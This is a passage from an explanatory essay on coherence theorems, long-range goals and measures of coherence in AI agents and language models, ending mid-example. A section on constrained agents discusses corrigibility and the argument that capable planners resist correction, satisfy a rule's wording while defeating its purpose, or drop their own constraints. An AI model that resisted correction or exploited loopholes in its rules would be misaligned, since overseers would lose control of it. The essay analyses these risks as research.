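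Suppose a run has 100 steps, with rewards at steps 50 and 100. The agent's choices in the first half must fit one ranking of the states at step 50, and its choices in the second half must fit one ranking of the states at step 100. The two rankings can conflict. For example, the agent may work to have a pizza rather than a carrot at step 50, even though it would reach a better final state from the carrot. A large enough reward for the pizza at step 50 explains this. The more often rewards arrive, the fewer choices have to fit the same ranking.

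Even a reward at every step can't explain all behaviour if it depends only on the agent's current state. An example is the earlier agent that never leaves whichever of three connected rooms it starts in. If being in the hall at the next step had a higher total value than being in the library, an agent in the library should move. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the rooms at every step. To explain its behaviour otherwise, we have to reward the act of staying, or let the state record where the agent was one step earlier. As with the two doors, any behaviour can be explained once rewards can depend on how the agent reached its current state.

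### How many runs an observer needs

Even where routes meet, one run can't show that an agent is indifferent to where it finishes, because it may have wanted to finish exactly where it did. Watching the agent that never moves from more starting points gradually narrows the possibilities:

| Starting rooms observed | Most varied values that still fit |
|---|---|
| Hall | hall above library and kitchen, which may differ |
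| Hall and library | hall and library equal, kitchen lower |
| Hall, library and kitchen | all equal |

To show that all final states have equal value, an observer must see the agent finish in every one of them while others were available. With a hundred final states, this takes at least a hundred runs. If the agent never finishes in even one of them, that state may be worth less than the others, and the policy passes the theorem's test. Two runs may still be enough to show that two particular states have equal value.

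A programmer can restart a program from any state, but not a person. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state. If a person remembers the first trial, the second trial starts from a different state, so choosing differently isn't necessarily inconsistent. An observer who applies the test to people has to argue that their memories don't affect the choice.

### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

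Another commenter accused Wentworth and Lorell of begging the question. Coherence theorems usually start from an agent's preferences and derive a utility function from conditions on them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* starts with values for final states and asks which policies are best for them. The commenter suggested that Wentworth and Lorell avoided money pumps only by skipping the step where such arguments are normally used.

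Wentworth replied that the theorem has a different purpose. It assumes that a system is optimising something far away, and describes how that system must behave. If a system makes and carries out long-term plans, it must act approximately as though it were maximising a utility function over distant things. The commenter accepted that they had misunderstood the theorem's scope.

Wentworth used one of his earlier results to define optimisation without mentioning an agent. On this account, optimising part of the world amounts to making its state shorter to describe in some fixed code. Suppose a pizza has a utility of 2, and a carrot and a cookie each have a utility of 1. A code can use 1 bit for the pizza and 2 bits for each of the others, so exchanging a carrot for a pizza gains one unit of utility and saves one bit.

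The commenter objected that we can choose the code after seeing what the system does. If a system always leaves a carrot behind, we can give the carrot the shortest description, so any system optimises something. They also claimed that any short-sighted maximiser can be redescribed as a far-sighted one, and vice versa. Wentworth denied this, and for policies he is right. A far-sighted agent always has a short-sighted equivalent, because we can reward it immediately with the long-run value of each action. But the agent that never moves has no far-sighted equivalent that prefers some final rooms to others. If the code gives the hall a shorter description than the library, the agent fails to shorten the description whenever it starts in the library, because it stays there. The commenter's method works for a single outcome, or where routes never meet.

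The theorem nevertheless gives no reason to expect an agent to care about the final state, and the commenter asked why a very capable AI system would. Wentworth's older answer was that people will train systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about those resources and can easily measure their use. The commenter thought there was still a large gap between having some preferences about a resource and maximising it relentlessly. Byrnes preferred to ask directly whether people are likely to build systems that act on preferences about the distant future. The answer depends on developers and training methods, so the theorem can't settle it.

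A later reviewer defended the theorem as resting on the weak assumption that an agent tries to avoid "shooting itself in the foot" by its own standards. The reviewer added that what counts as doing so depends on the agent's goals and environment. The assumption is weak because it leaves those goals open. The agent that never moves harms itself only if it prefers one room to another, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

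*What do people mean when they say that something will become more* raised the same issue with two chess programs, Deep Blue and the much stronger Stockfish. If each program's utility function merely lists the moves it prefers, both maximise utility perfectly, so we must restrict utility functions before we can call one program closer to a perfect maximiser than the other. The essay's author asked Wentworth whether his restriction was that the agent must be "non-myopic", meaning concerned with some future state of the world, and Wentworth confirmed that it was. He said he usually thinks of this as a matter of both space and time, but that the theorem gives some justification only for the version about time.

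Even the version about time doesn't require patience. Suppose the run ends at a fixed time T and the agent discounts by γ for each step of delay. At time t, a final state x has the discounted value

γᵀ⁻ᵗ · v(x)

The factor γᵀ⁻ᵗ is the same for every final state, so it can't change their order unless γ is 0. An agent with γ = 0.001 therefore has the same optimal policies as an agent with γ = 1.

An agent's patience would matter if anything of value were available besides the final state. Suppose two final states are worth 2 and 3, and the run ends in ten steps. For an agent with discount factor γ = 0.5, the difference between them is now worth 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so an immediate reward of 0.001 is enough to make it give up the better state. An agent with γ = 1 would need a reward of more than 1. The theorem excludes such rewards, so an agent can pass the test and still give up its distant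 goal for a very small immediate reward.

### Agents that also care how they act

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* contrasts long-range planning with the behaviour of a rock. Byrnes objected that this could suggest a false choice between an agent that coherently pursues a long-term goal and something uninteresting. His counterexample was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour and integrity at all times.

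Suppose Bob gives each plan a score of minus his debt at the end of the year, minus 500 for every lie he tells. In one situation he can clear his debt only by lying to a customer, and in another he can clear it by working overtime.

| Situation | Plan | Final debt | Lies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | deceive the customer | 0 | 1 | −500 |
| Customer | tell the truth | 200 | 0 | −200 |
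| Overtime | work the extra hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtime | go home early | 200 | 0 | −200 |

Bob tells the truth in the first situation and works the extra hours in the second. If final states record only his debt, he first chose a debt of 200 over no debt and later chose the reverse. The test then gives both outcomes the same value, although Bob may spend the whole year trying to repay what he owes. He fails the test without being short-sighted, as does the night watchman on his rounds.

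In an earlier essay, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separated preferences about future states from all other preferences. He was interested in corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In the discussion of that essay, he complained that others had imagined powerful agents devoted entirely to long-term outcomes, but not agents only partly devoted to them. He thought a partly devoted agent might be only modestly less powerful, and could still modify itself, find creative ways to reach its goals and keep its preferences after reflecting on them. Byrnes offered this as a sketch of a proposal and did not claim to have shown that anyone could build such an agent.

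By 2026, defenders of such agents had turned to practical examples. A chess program that considers only legal moves never tries to hack the computer it runs on, yet such programs play far better than any person. Similarly, developers with a profit-maximising trading program could train a second program to copy the first program's next trade if it would be legal, and otherwise to make no trade. The second program maximises a valid utility function, which gives 1 for each action that follows this rule and 0 for any other. MONA is a related attempt to train such agents, using approval of individual actions.

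Applying the trading rule to one action at a time can lose money. Suppose the original program pays 10 for a legal position that will let it make 100 through illegal manipulation the next day. The copy makes the legal purchase, stops before the manipulation and loses the 10. To compete with unconstrained traders, the program must take the rule into account when it plans.

It is also harder to train a program to obey the law than to make a profit, because a developer sees its profit every day but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training an unconstrained program and then a constrained copy might cost about twice as much as training one, and the developers would have to control the unconstrained program in the meantime. Companies still have reason to pay, since few would trust an agent that breaks rules whenever it calculates that breaking them is better. That reason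 becomes weaker if companies are racing one another or want to give their systems much broader authority.

The strongest objection to such agents is that their constraints may not last. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses systems that suspend part of their problem-solving when programmers try to correct them. It argues that such exceptions are far more fragile than a unified set of dispositions would be, and that researchers have had trouble even defining corrigible behaviour in simple models. The worry is that a capable planner will look for ways to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, if Bob objects only to telling lies himself, he can hire someone else to deceive the customer.

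Bob could also get rid of his scruples by taking a pill that will make him willing to lie tomorrow. If he subtracts points only for lies told today, he scores 0 by taking the pill and lying tomorrow, and −200 by staying honest, so he takes it. If he subtracts 500 for a lie on any day, he scores −500 by taking the pill, so he refuses. An agent that cares only about its present conduct therefore has no reason to preserve that concern. A lasting constraint has to cover the agent's future conduct too, which makes it a form of long-range preference.

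This second version of Bob shows that an agent can be consistent, plan far ahead and keep its constraints. Neither coherence nor the final-state theorem rules out such an agent. The supplement argues that it would be hard to produce one and to check that its constraints had no loopholes.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Wentworth agreed that Byrnes's point about trees was technically correct, but noted that the theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state at every step. No real agent observes the speed of every air molecule, so describing the world finely enough to preserve every trace of the past violates this assumption.

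Random outcomes are a minor problem if the agent will see which state it has reached, because we can average over the values of the possible states. But Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only limited information about its state.

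Suppose a pizza is in one of two closed boxes, left or right, and an agent can open only one. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the pizza is in the left box, so if it wants the pizza, it should open that one. Since it can't tell which box holds the pizza, it must make the same choice wherever the pizza is.

| Actual state | Agent opens | Result | Result available in the other box |
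|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza on the left | left | pizza | nothing |
| Pizza on the right | left | nothing | pizza |

The agent wants the pizza and makes the best choice it can. But it chooses pizza over nothing in one state and nothing over pizza in the other, so an observer who applies the theorem concludes that it values the two equally.

The proof relies on the best result available from each state, so it fails when the agent can't tell which state it is in. If the pizza is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, both states have a value of 1, because some box contains the pizza in each. But the agent can't choose the correct box in both, and it expects only 0.8. What it can achieve depends on what it knows. If it could first spend a step reading a label that shows where the pizza is, its expected result would rise to 1, although the pizza would be no closer. An agent may also change the world to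 store information, for instance by marking a box so that it can recognise it later. The theorem doesn't cover such actions, because it assumes an agent that already sees everything relevant.

We could assign values to the agent's beliefs instead of to the actual states. However, an observer who sees only the choices would then have to infer the beliefs and values together, which is a large part of what a theorem for partial observation would need to do. An agent that always opens the left box may want the pizza and believe it is probably on the left, or it may want to avoid the pizza and believe it is probably on the right.

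## Measuring coherence in policies and trained models, 2024 to 2026

The final-state theorem sorts policies into those that fit some unequal values for final states and those that don't. Trained programs make mistakes, so researchers need a graded score to compare them. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) proposed a score that compares how likely a policy is to result from maximising a random reward with how likely it is to result from picking actions at random.

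### Counting the rewards that fit a policy

Every policy is optimal for some reward on single steps, but some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. Xu, Ngo and Soto turn this difference into a ratio:

C(π) = P(π, if drawn from the optimal policies for a random reward) / P(π, if its actions are random)

In the basic version, each transition between states has its own reward, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A score above 1 means reward maximisers adopt the policy more often than chance would produce it.

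We can calculate the score exactly in a small case. Suppose there are two rooms, a hall and a library, and at each step the agent can stay or move to the other room. There are four policies, and choosing at random gives each a probability of 1/4.

| Policy | Score if γ = 0 | Score if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in whichever room it is in | 1 | 0.12 |
| Always move to the other room | 1 | 1.17 |
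| Go to the hall and stay there | 1 | 1.36 |
| Go to the library and stay there | 1 | 1.36 |

With γ = 0.9, always staying in the current room is optimal only if the rewards for staying are almost equal in the two rooms. Otherwise the agent does better by moving once to the room where staying gives the higher reward. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the two immediate rewards available in each room. Either is equally likely to be larger, so all four policies are equally likely to be optimal. The score therefore measures how closely a policy resembles those of agents with the discount factor the experimenter chose. If that factor is 0, the score doesn't distinguish between the four policies.

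Xu, Ngo and Soto argue that myopic policies will tend to score low. They reason that a myopic policy takes an action in some state because the immediate reward there is very high, and that many other policies take the same action in that state, so the myopic policy is only one of many that the reward could have produced. But policies that agree in that one state are optimal for the same reward only if they are also optimal in every other state, and exact ties almost never occur when rewards come from a continuous range. The table supports the argument only in part. Staying in the current room scores low at γ = 0.9, but going to the library scores high, and an agent with γ = 0 may also go to the library.

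For larger environments, the researchers estimated the score. Each environment had ten states with four actions in each, which allows 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. The agent could always stay where it was, and γ was 0.9. The researchers generated environments at random. In half of them, they placed random rewards on a random number of transitions and found an optimal policy. They assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing the rewards. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means a score of 4.

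The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put forever. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, and optimal policies did so in fewer. The next best features were the number of ways out of the states the policy visits and the number of steps before it starts repeating itself. Optimal policies tended to pass through states with more ways out. Combining features raised the accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04.

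These results are stronger evidence about consistency of action than about the pursuit of distant outcomes, because the optimal policies were computed with a γ of 0.9, which already gives weight to future rewards. The results also depend on the environment. When each action led to a random mixture of states, the optimal policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, and the most common one appeared only one to three times, so a classifier had little to detect. The classifiers also failed to distinguish policies optimal for rewards on a few transitions from policies optimal for rewards on every transition.

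### A taxi driver that practises too long

A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), came closer to measuring the pursuit of distant outcomes. It used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a program drives to a passenger, picks them up and delivers them. The experimenters trained 50 policies on random rewards given only in states where a run ends, and 50 on random rewards given for every transition. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of reward had produced a policy. With suitable settings and enough attempts, its loss, a measure of its errors, fell below 0.2 on policies it had not seen.

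They also tried the classifiers on three other sets of policies. The first had trained for 20,000 runs on the normal Taxi task, which gives 20 points for a correct delivery and takes away 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and 1 for any other step. The second added a search through possible future moves. They made the third by taking the first and changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores matched their expectations about which policies were more coherent.

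In a further, less encouraging check, the score of policies trained on the normal task rose up to about 10,000 runs of training and then declined. There is no obvious reason why further training on the same task would make a policy less directed towards it. The classifier was trained on policies with only 1,000 runs of training, so its score may partly reflect how closely a policy resembles a half-trained one. The follow-up acknowledges that the classifier doesn't generalise indefinitely, and that scoring a model this way might take about as much computation as training it.

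The method also failed in CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state. Rewarding particular end states then amounts to assigning random rewards everywhere. The final-state theorem no longer constrains behaviour when routes never meet, for a similar reason.

### Exits at different distances

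In the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Wentworth recommended checking policies against the Bellman condition with no immediate reward, which is the restriction he used in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. Another participant developed this into a test that brings patience back in. We draw a boundary around part of an environment and assume that the agent receives a reward only when it leaves. Then we ask:

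1. When the policy goes to an exit, does it take the shortest path?
2. For each pair of exits it uses, is there a fixed number k such that it goes to one unless the other is at least k steps closer?
3. Do these comparisons combine into a ranking of all the exits?

The number k follows from the discount factor and the values of the exits. Suppose exit A is worth v_A and is a steps away, while exit B is worth v_B, a smaller positive amount, and is b steps away. The agent goes to A when

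γᵃ · v_A > γᵇ · v_B

Dividing by γᵃ · v_B gives v_A/v_B > (1/γ)ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Taking logarithms then gives

a − b < log(v_A/v_B) / log(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the number of extra steps at which the agent switches from A to B. Since steps are whole numbers, k is this number rounded up, apart from ties. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, an agent with γ = 0.9 walks six extra steps to reach A, but not seven.

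| γ | Extra steps at which a 10 loses to a 5 | Value ratio that would put the change at 6.58 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 6.58 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1.07 |
| 1 | never | none |

Discounting makes no difference in the final-state theorem, but here the agent reaches different exits at different times, so its discount factor affects where it goes. The turning point alone doesn't reveal the discount factor, though, as the last column of the table shows. An agent with γ = 0.5 that values A 96 times as much as B behaves like an agent with γ = 0.9 that values A twice as much as B. Adding more exits doesn't help, because multiplying every log(v) and log(1/γ) by the same number leaves every turning point unchanged. As with planting and selling seed, the experimenter has to know the rewards before inferring a horizon from the behaviour.

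The test can still detect inconsistency when the rewards are unknown. Suppose a third exit, C, is worth 2.5. For γ = 0.9, the turning points are 6.58 steps between A and B, 6.58 between B and C, and 13.16 between A and C. The third must equal the sum of the other two for any exit values and discount factor. An agent that had the first two turning points but gave up A for C to save only three steps would fail.

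Hyperbolic discounters fail too, because their k isn't fixed. Suppose the weight on a reward is 1/(1 + delay) and the 5 is b steps away. The agent then prefers the 10 when it is fewer than b + 1 steps further away than the 5. This turning point is 2 extra steps when the 5 is one step away and 11 when it is ten steps away. Requiring a fixed k therefore has the same role as Strotz's requirement of a constant discount rate.

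But a finite k doesn't prove that the agent discounts. An agent with γ = 1 that loses 0.76 per step would also choose the 5 over the 10 after about 6.58 extra steps. The test rules this out by assuming that nothing inside the boundary matters to the agent. An experimenter can make that true in a designed task but can only guess whether it holds elsewhere. The test's proposer also expected a practical score to tolerate a few contradictions.

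A third participant suggested measuring coherence by how quickly a policy settles down. We write the policy as a matrix that shows which state follows which, then add up the absolute values of the real parts of its eigenvalues, which describe the matrix's long-run behaviour. A lower total counts as more coherent. With three connected rooms, an agent that always goes to the library scores 1, one that walks round all three in a circle scores 2, and one that never moves scores 3. The score suits an agent whose goal is to reach one state quickly and stay there. The night watchman scores as less coherent only because he has a different goal, which is to visit every room.

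### Predicting one's own later choices

A program can also fail to act on its goal because it wrongly predicts what it will do next. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) studies programs that first learn to predict behaviour and then choose actions according to what usually precedes success. These programs are autoregressive, meaning they choose one action, observe the new situation and choose again in the same way.

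In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one path leads quickly to the finish and counts as a success, while the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both paths lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The program has learned from runners who chose at random. Half of those who took the ridge succeeded, as did three quarters of those who took the forest. The program therefore chooses the ridge and the forest in the ratio 1/2 to 3/4, so it takes the ridge 40 per cent of the time.

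This would make sense if the program were going to choose at random at the fork. But it will repeat the same calculation there, find that nobody succeeded by way of the chasm, and always take the right path. Taking the ridge is therefore certain to succeed, and the program prefers the forest only because its estimate assumes it will behave like the runners it learned from. Like a naive chooser, it mispredicts its own behaviour from the start, but its preferences never change.

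Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the gap between a policy and the policy that its own future returns recommend. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its present policy π. The recommended policy gives each action a weight of

exp(Q(s, a)/δ)

where δ (delta), called the temperature, sets how strongly better prospects count. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, added up over the run. It is zero when they are identical. With δ = 1, the weights are simply the probabilities of success, 1 for the ridge and 3/4 for the forest. The recommended policy takes the ridge 57 per cent of the time, so the program's 40 per cent is incoherent.

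The usual remedy is to train the program on its own runs and ask again which actions precede success. In the mountain race, each round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3:

| Rounds of retraining | Takes the ridge | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 54% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 92% | 98.1% |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining reduces incoherence and raises the return. They show that in deterministic environments retraining corresponds to lowering the temperature, which is why the runner goes past 57 per cent and approaches 100. They also describe retraining as repeatedly adding the program's updated preferences over actions to the reward. This spreads a reward from the end of the run to earlier steps, much as a designer can reward an agent immediately for long-run value. They checked the main results numerically in environments small enough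 for a program to list every state.

Coherence here means that an agent's present choice is consistent with its own later ones. A perfectly coherent policy can still fail. The policy that takes the ridge 57 per cent of the time is perfectly coherent at δ = 1 but succeeds only 89 per cent of the time, whereas a policy that always takes the ridge never fails. The measure also doesn't show how far ahead the agent cares, since the proofs set γ to 1 and take the length of the run as given.

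### Consistent answers from language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and made each model choose between them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, with the order reversed in half, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. By default they compared about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

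They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the fitted utilities correctly predict choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting, the answers are consistent with a single ranking.

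| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a preference | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Accuracy rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers also looked for cycles in preferences among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Deciding each preference by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Simple linear formulas could also recover the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models, but they did little better than chance in a model with about a billion parameters.

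Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers under different wordings as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But a forced choice can't show directly whether a model has a preferential gap, and the fitted utility model can hide one. One example is the agent that prefers a Fabergé egg with an extra dollar to the egg alone but can't rank a wedding album against either. The fit could assign utilities of 0 to the egg, 0.3 to the egg with the dollar and 0.15 to the album, with spreads of 0.1 for both eggs and 3 for the album. It would then predict that the agent chooses the egg with the dollar over the egg alone 98 per cent of the time, and chooses between the album and either egg almost at random. The album's large spread represents what Thornley would call a gap. High average confidence limits how common such gaps can be, but doesn't rule them out.

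Readers mainly objected that Mazeika and colleagues described models' outputs as shaped by utility maximisation when they had shown only that the models' answers to simple questions agree with one another. People often say they prefer one thing and choose another, and a model might do the same. A defender pointed to a test with free-form questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. He added that asking a language model what to do is the only way to make it act. One critic replied that these answers were still statements of preference. To show utility maximisation, an experimenter would have to put a model in varied situations where its actions have consequences, and check that one utility function explains what it does. The critic is right that the fit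 establishes only that the answers are consistent.

Consistent answers also don't show how patient a model is. To measure that, the experimenter has to ask about dated rewards, such as a choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 12. Even then, a model that discounts hyperbolically could pass the consistency test perfectly, because it gives all its answers on day 0, and its ranking of dated rewards from that day contains no cycle. Its switch from the later reward to the earlier one appears only if the experimenter asks again on day 10 or lets the model act then.

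### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Some researchers doubt that greater intelligence makes agents more coherent at all. They expect capable AI systems to fail less like agents pursuing a wrong goal than like a "hot mess", whose actions undermine one another. One way to tell the two apart is to repeat a task many times and divide the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers

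Squared bias comes from errors that repeat, and variance comes from errors that vary between answers. If the correct answer is 100, a model that always answers 90 and a model that answers 90 or 110 with equal probability both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all squared bias and the second's is all variance.

The share of error due to variance, when used as a measure of incoherence, doesn't show how much harm the scatter does. A third model that answers 99 or 101 also has a variance share of 100 per cent, although its squared error is a hundred times smaller than that of the model that always answers 90. As models improve, the share can rise even though their answers scatter less, because their bias shrinks faster.

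The effect of task length is similarly ambiguous. Suppose each step of a task adds independent scatter with a variance of 25. If the bias is 10 however long the task lasts, the variance share rises from 20 per cent after one step to 96 per cent after a hundred. If instead each step adds a bias of 1 in the same direction, the bias after a hundred steps is 100 and the share falls from 96 per cent to 20. A rising share in long tasks would therefore be evidence that systematic errors accumulate more slowly than random ones. This concerns the consistency of a model's errors, and a completely myopic model could produce either pattern.

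In an earlier informal survey that supported the "hot mess" view, people judged how coherent various entities are, and tended to rate a thermostat as more coherent than a company such as Google. Readers objected that the survey's questions mixed two properties. One is how well a single fixed goal explains what an entity does, and a thermostat scores well on this because it does so little. The other is whether an entity's parts work against each other, as when a person repeatedly makes a commitment, abandons it and makes it again. An agent with many complicated goals may score badly on the first property even if its parts don't conflict.

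The readers also disagreed about whether ability and coherence go together. One gave the example of a student who memorises theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else, and who can then solve more problems but has less well integrated knowledge. Another replied that solving a new problem requires a long chain of steps that fit together, and that AI companies are trying to build this ability. Both may be right, because the first point compares how well an agent uses its abilities with how well it could use them, while the second concerns how much it can coordinate in total. For example, a large company can waste more effort than a small one and still complete projects that the small one could not attempt.

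## What stronger forms of non-myopia would require

Wentworth's theorem supports non-myopia over time but not over space. When asked in 2025 to define non-myopia over both, he pointed to a picture that he thought was almost a definition. Someone who controls many small antennas together can make their weak waves add up to one beam that travels a long way. Similarly, an agent's small actions in different places and at different times can add up to a single distant effect.

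Agents can be non-myopic in other ways. An agent may have unlimited patience, plan around what it doesn't know, keep a goal that reaches past its training, or care how long it will run. A theorem about any of these would need assumptions that Wentworth and Lorell's final-state theorem doesn't make.

### Influence over a distance

Wentworth represents the world as a network of variables, each of which depends on some of the others. Two parts of the network are far apart if many layers lie between them, where a layer is a set of variables that every influence from one side to the other must pass through. For someone planning a party, the layers might be the state of the world on each day until the party. Wentworth calls an agent's steering of something many layers away "optimisation at a distance". A rock doesn't do this, because it leaves the room around it much as it was, even though we can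 say that it "wants" to do whatever it does.

Most information is lost as it passes through such layers. *The Telephone Theorem*, an essay on this process, compares the layers to players in a game of Telephone, who whisper a message along a line. Over a long enough distance, the only information that survives is what every layer passes on perfectly. For example, the air around a toaster carries its warmth across the room but not the movements of individual molecules.

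To measure optimisation, Wentworth compares how probable a layer's states are when the agent is at work (opt) with how probable they are in a reference case (ref), such as an agent that acts at random. The number of bits of optimisation applied to a layer M is

D(M) = Σ P(m | opt) · log₂[ P(m | opt) / P(m | ref) ]

where m runs over the states of the layer. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. The probability of each of those slots rises from 1/16 to 1/4, which amounts to log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

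Wentworth proves that this number can't increase from one layer to the next:

D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ)

The proof assumes that only the agent differs between the two cases, so each layer affects the next by the same rules in both. We can then write the difference between the two cases, for both layers together, in two ways:

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + 0

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term can't be negative, so D(Mᵢ₊₁) is at most D(Mᵢ). For example, suppose a friend reads the marble's slot in poor light and half the time reports one of the 16 slots at random. The report contains only 0.45 bits of optimisation. If a second friend passes the report on but also names a random slot half the time, 0.12 bits remain.

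The bit count depends on the reference case. A reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. If the reference is random key presses, a player can apply at most 36 million bits in an hour. If the reference is a player who never touches the keyboard, a single key press counts as infinitely many bits. The count also doesn't measure importance. A few lines of code sent to a server could start a program that transforms the world. Typing them takes few bits, though choosing the program's goal would take more.

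The inequality limits what an agent can achieve far away, but it doesn't imply that a consistent agent will try to achieve anything there. To show that, we need something like the final-state theorem, and part of its proof carries over. If only the condition of a distant forest at time T has value, we can draw the theorem's arrows between conditions of the forest instead of whole final states, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A controller whose only goal is to have its own casing at 20 degrees at time T passes the original test. It will probably fail the forest test, because it leaves the forest standing or burnt depending on which keeps the casing at 20 degrees.

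A full theorem about space would be harder to prove. If the forest is many layers away, the agent receives only a summary of its condition, and the 2024 proof fails when the agent can't see the whole state. The theorem would also have to exclude anything of value in the layers in between and specify which layers count, since an observer can usually divide the same world into layers in several ways.

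### Patience without limit

The final-state theorem holds for any discount factor above 0 because nothing of value arrives before the end. In a task with no end, patience affects which policy is best, and the most patient agents have no discount factor at all. One way to define them uses the long-run average reward of a policy π:

g(π) = lim (1/T) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T grows without limit

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this criterion to the mathematician Ronald Howard in 1960. The criterion's weakness is that rewards in any finite period don't affect the average. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then earns 2 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 2 per step from the start.

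David Blackwell's 1962 criterion removes this weakness. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it is optimal at that factor and at every higher one below 1. The agent that wastes a million steps fails this test, because at any discount factor above 0 it does worse than the one that starts earning at once. Arthur Veinott later connected the two criteria with a series of increasingly selective ones, which reaches Blackwell optimality by the time its index equals the number of states.

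*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can repeat a printer loop, which earns an average of 1 per step, or a mail loop, which earns 2. A discounting agent chooses the printer if γ is below about 0.803. These figures fit a printer loop that pays 5 every five steps and a mail loop that pays 20 every ten. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore chooses the mail, as a patient agent does. To separate them, we can make the mail loop longer and keep its average at 2:

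| Mail loop | Value of mail at γ = 0.9 (printer: 8.0) | Value of mail at γ = 0.99 (printer: 98.0) | Lowest γ that favours mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 every 10 steps | 11.9 | 191.1 | 0.803 |
| 40 every 20 steps | 6.2 | 181.5 | 0.924 |
| 400 every 200 steps | almost 0 | 62.5 | 0.994 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 gives up the mail when the loop takes 20 steps, and the agent with γ = 0.99 gives it up when the loop takes 200. A Blackwell-optimal agent always chooses the mail.

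The last column is an instance of what *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is optimal for a discounting agent is also Blackwell optimal. The paper proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a factor, so a programmer who knows it can find a perfectly patient policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem. But as the table shows, the factor depends on the environment, and no single value below 1 is high enough for all of them. A high discount factor also makes it harder to distinguish the values of different states. If the average reward is 7 per step and γ is 0.99, every state has a base value of about 700, and the program has to detect small differences around it.

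An observer can't establish unlimited patience from one finite environment, because some γ below 1 produces the same choices there. They would need a series of environments with longer and longer delays. The usual axioms don't lead to unlimited patience either, because Koopmans's sensitivity postulate requires the first period to matter, and no change in a single period affects a long-run average. A theorem about average reward would have to replace that postulate with an assumption that only the long run matters, as Marklund and Van Roy's axiom does. It would then have to prove that the agent ranks endless programmes by their averages rather than, say, by their worst long stretch.

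### Acting on beliefs

An agent that can't see the whole state has to plan with a belief b, a list of the probabilities it gives to each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

where the sum runs over the states s it might have been in. The Bellman condition then applies to beliefs instead of states:

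V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The second sum runs over the agent's possible observations. It gives information value, because an action that changes nothing in the world can still lead to a belief with a higher V.

For example, the agent that could open only one of two boxes to find a pizza might first spend a step smelling them. The smell points to the correct box 90 per cent of the time. Without discounting, the agent's chances of getting the pizza are:

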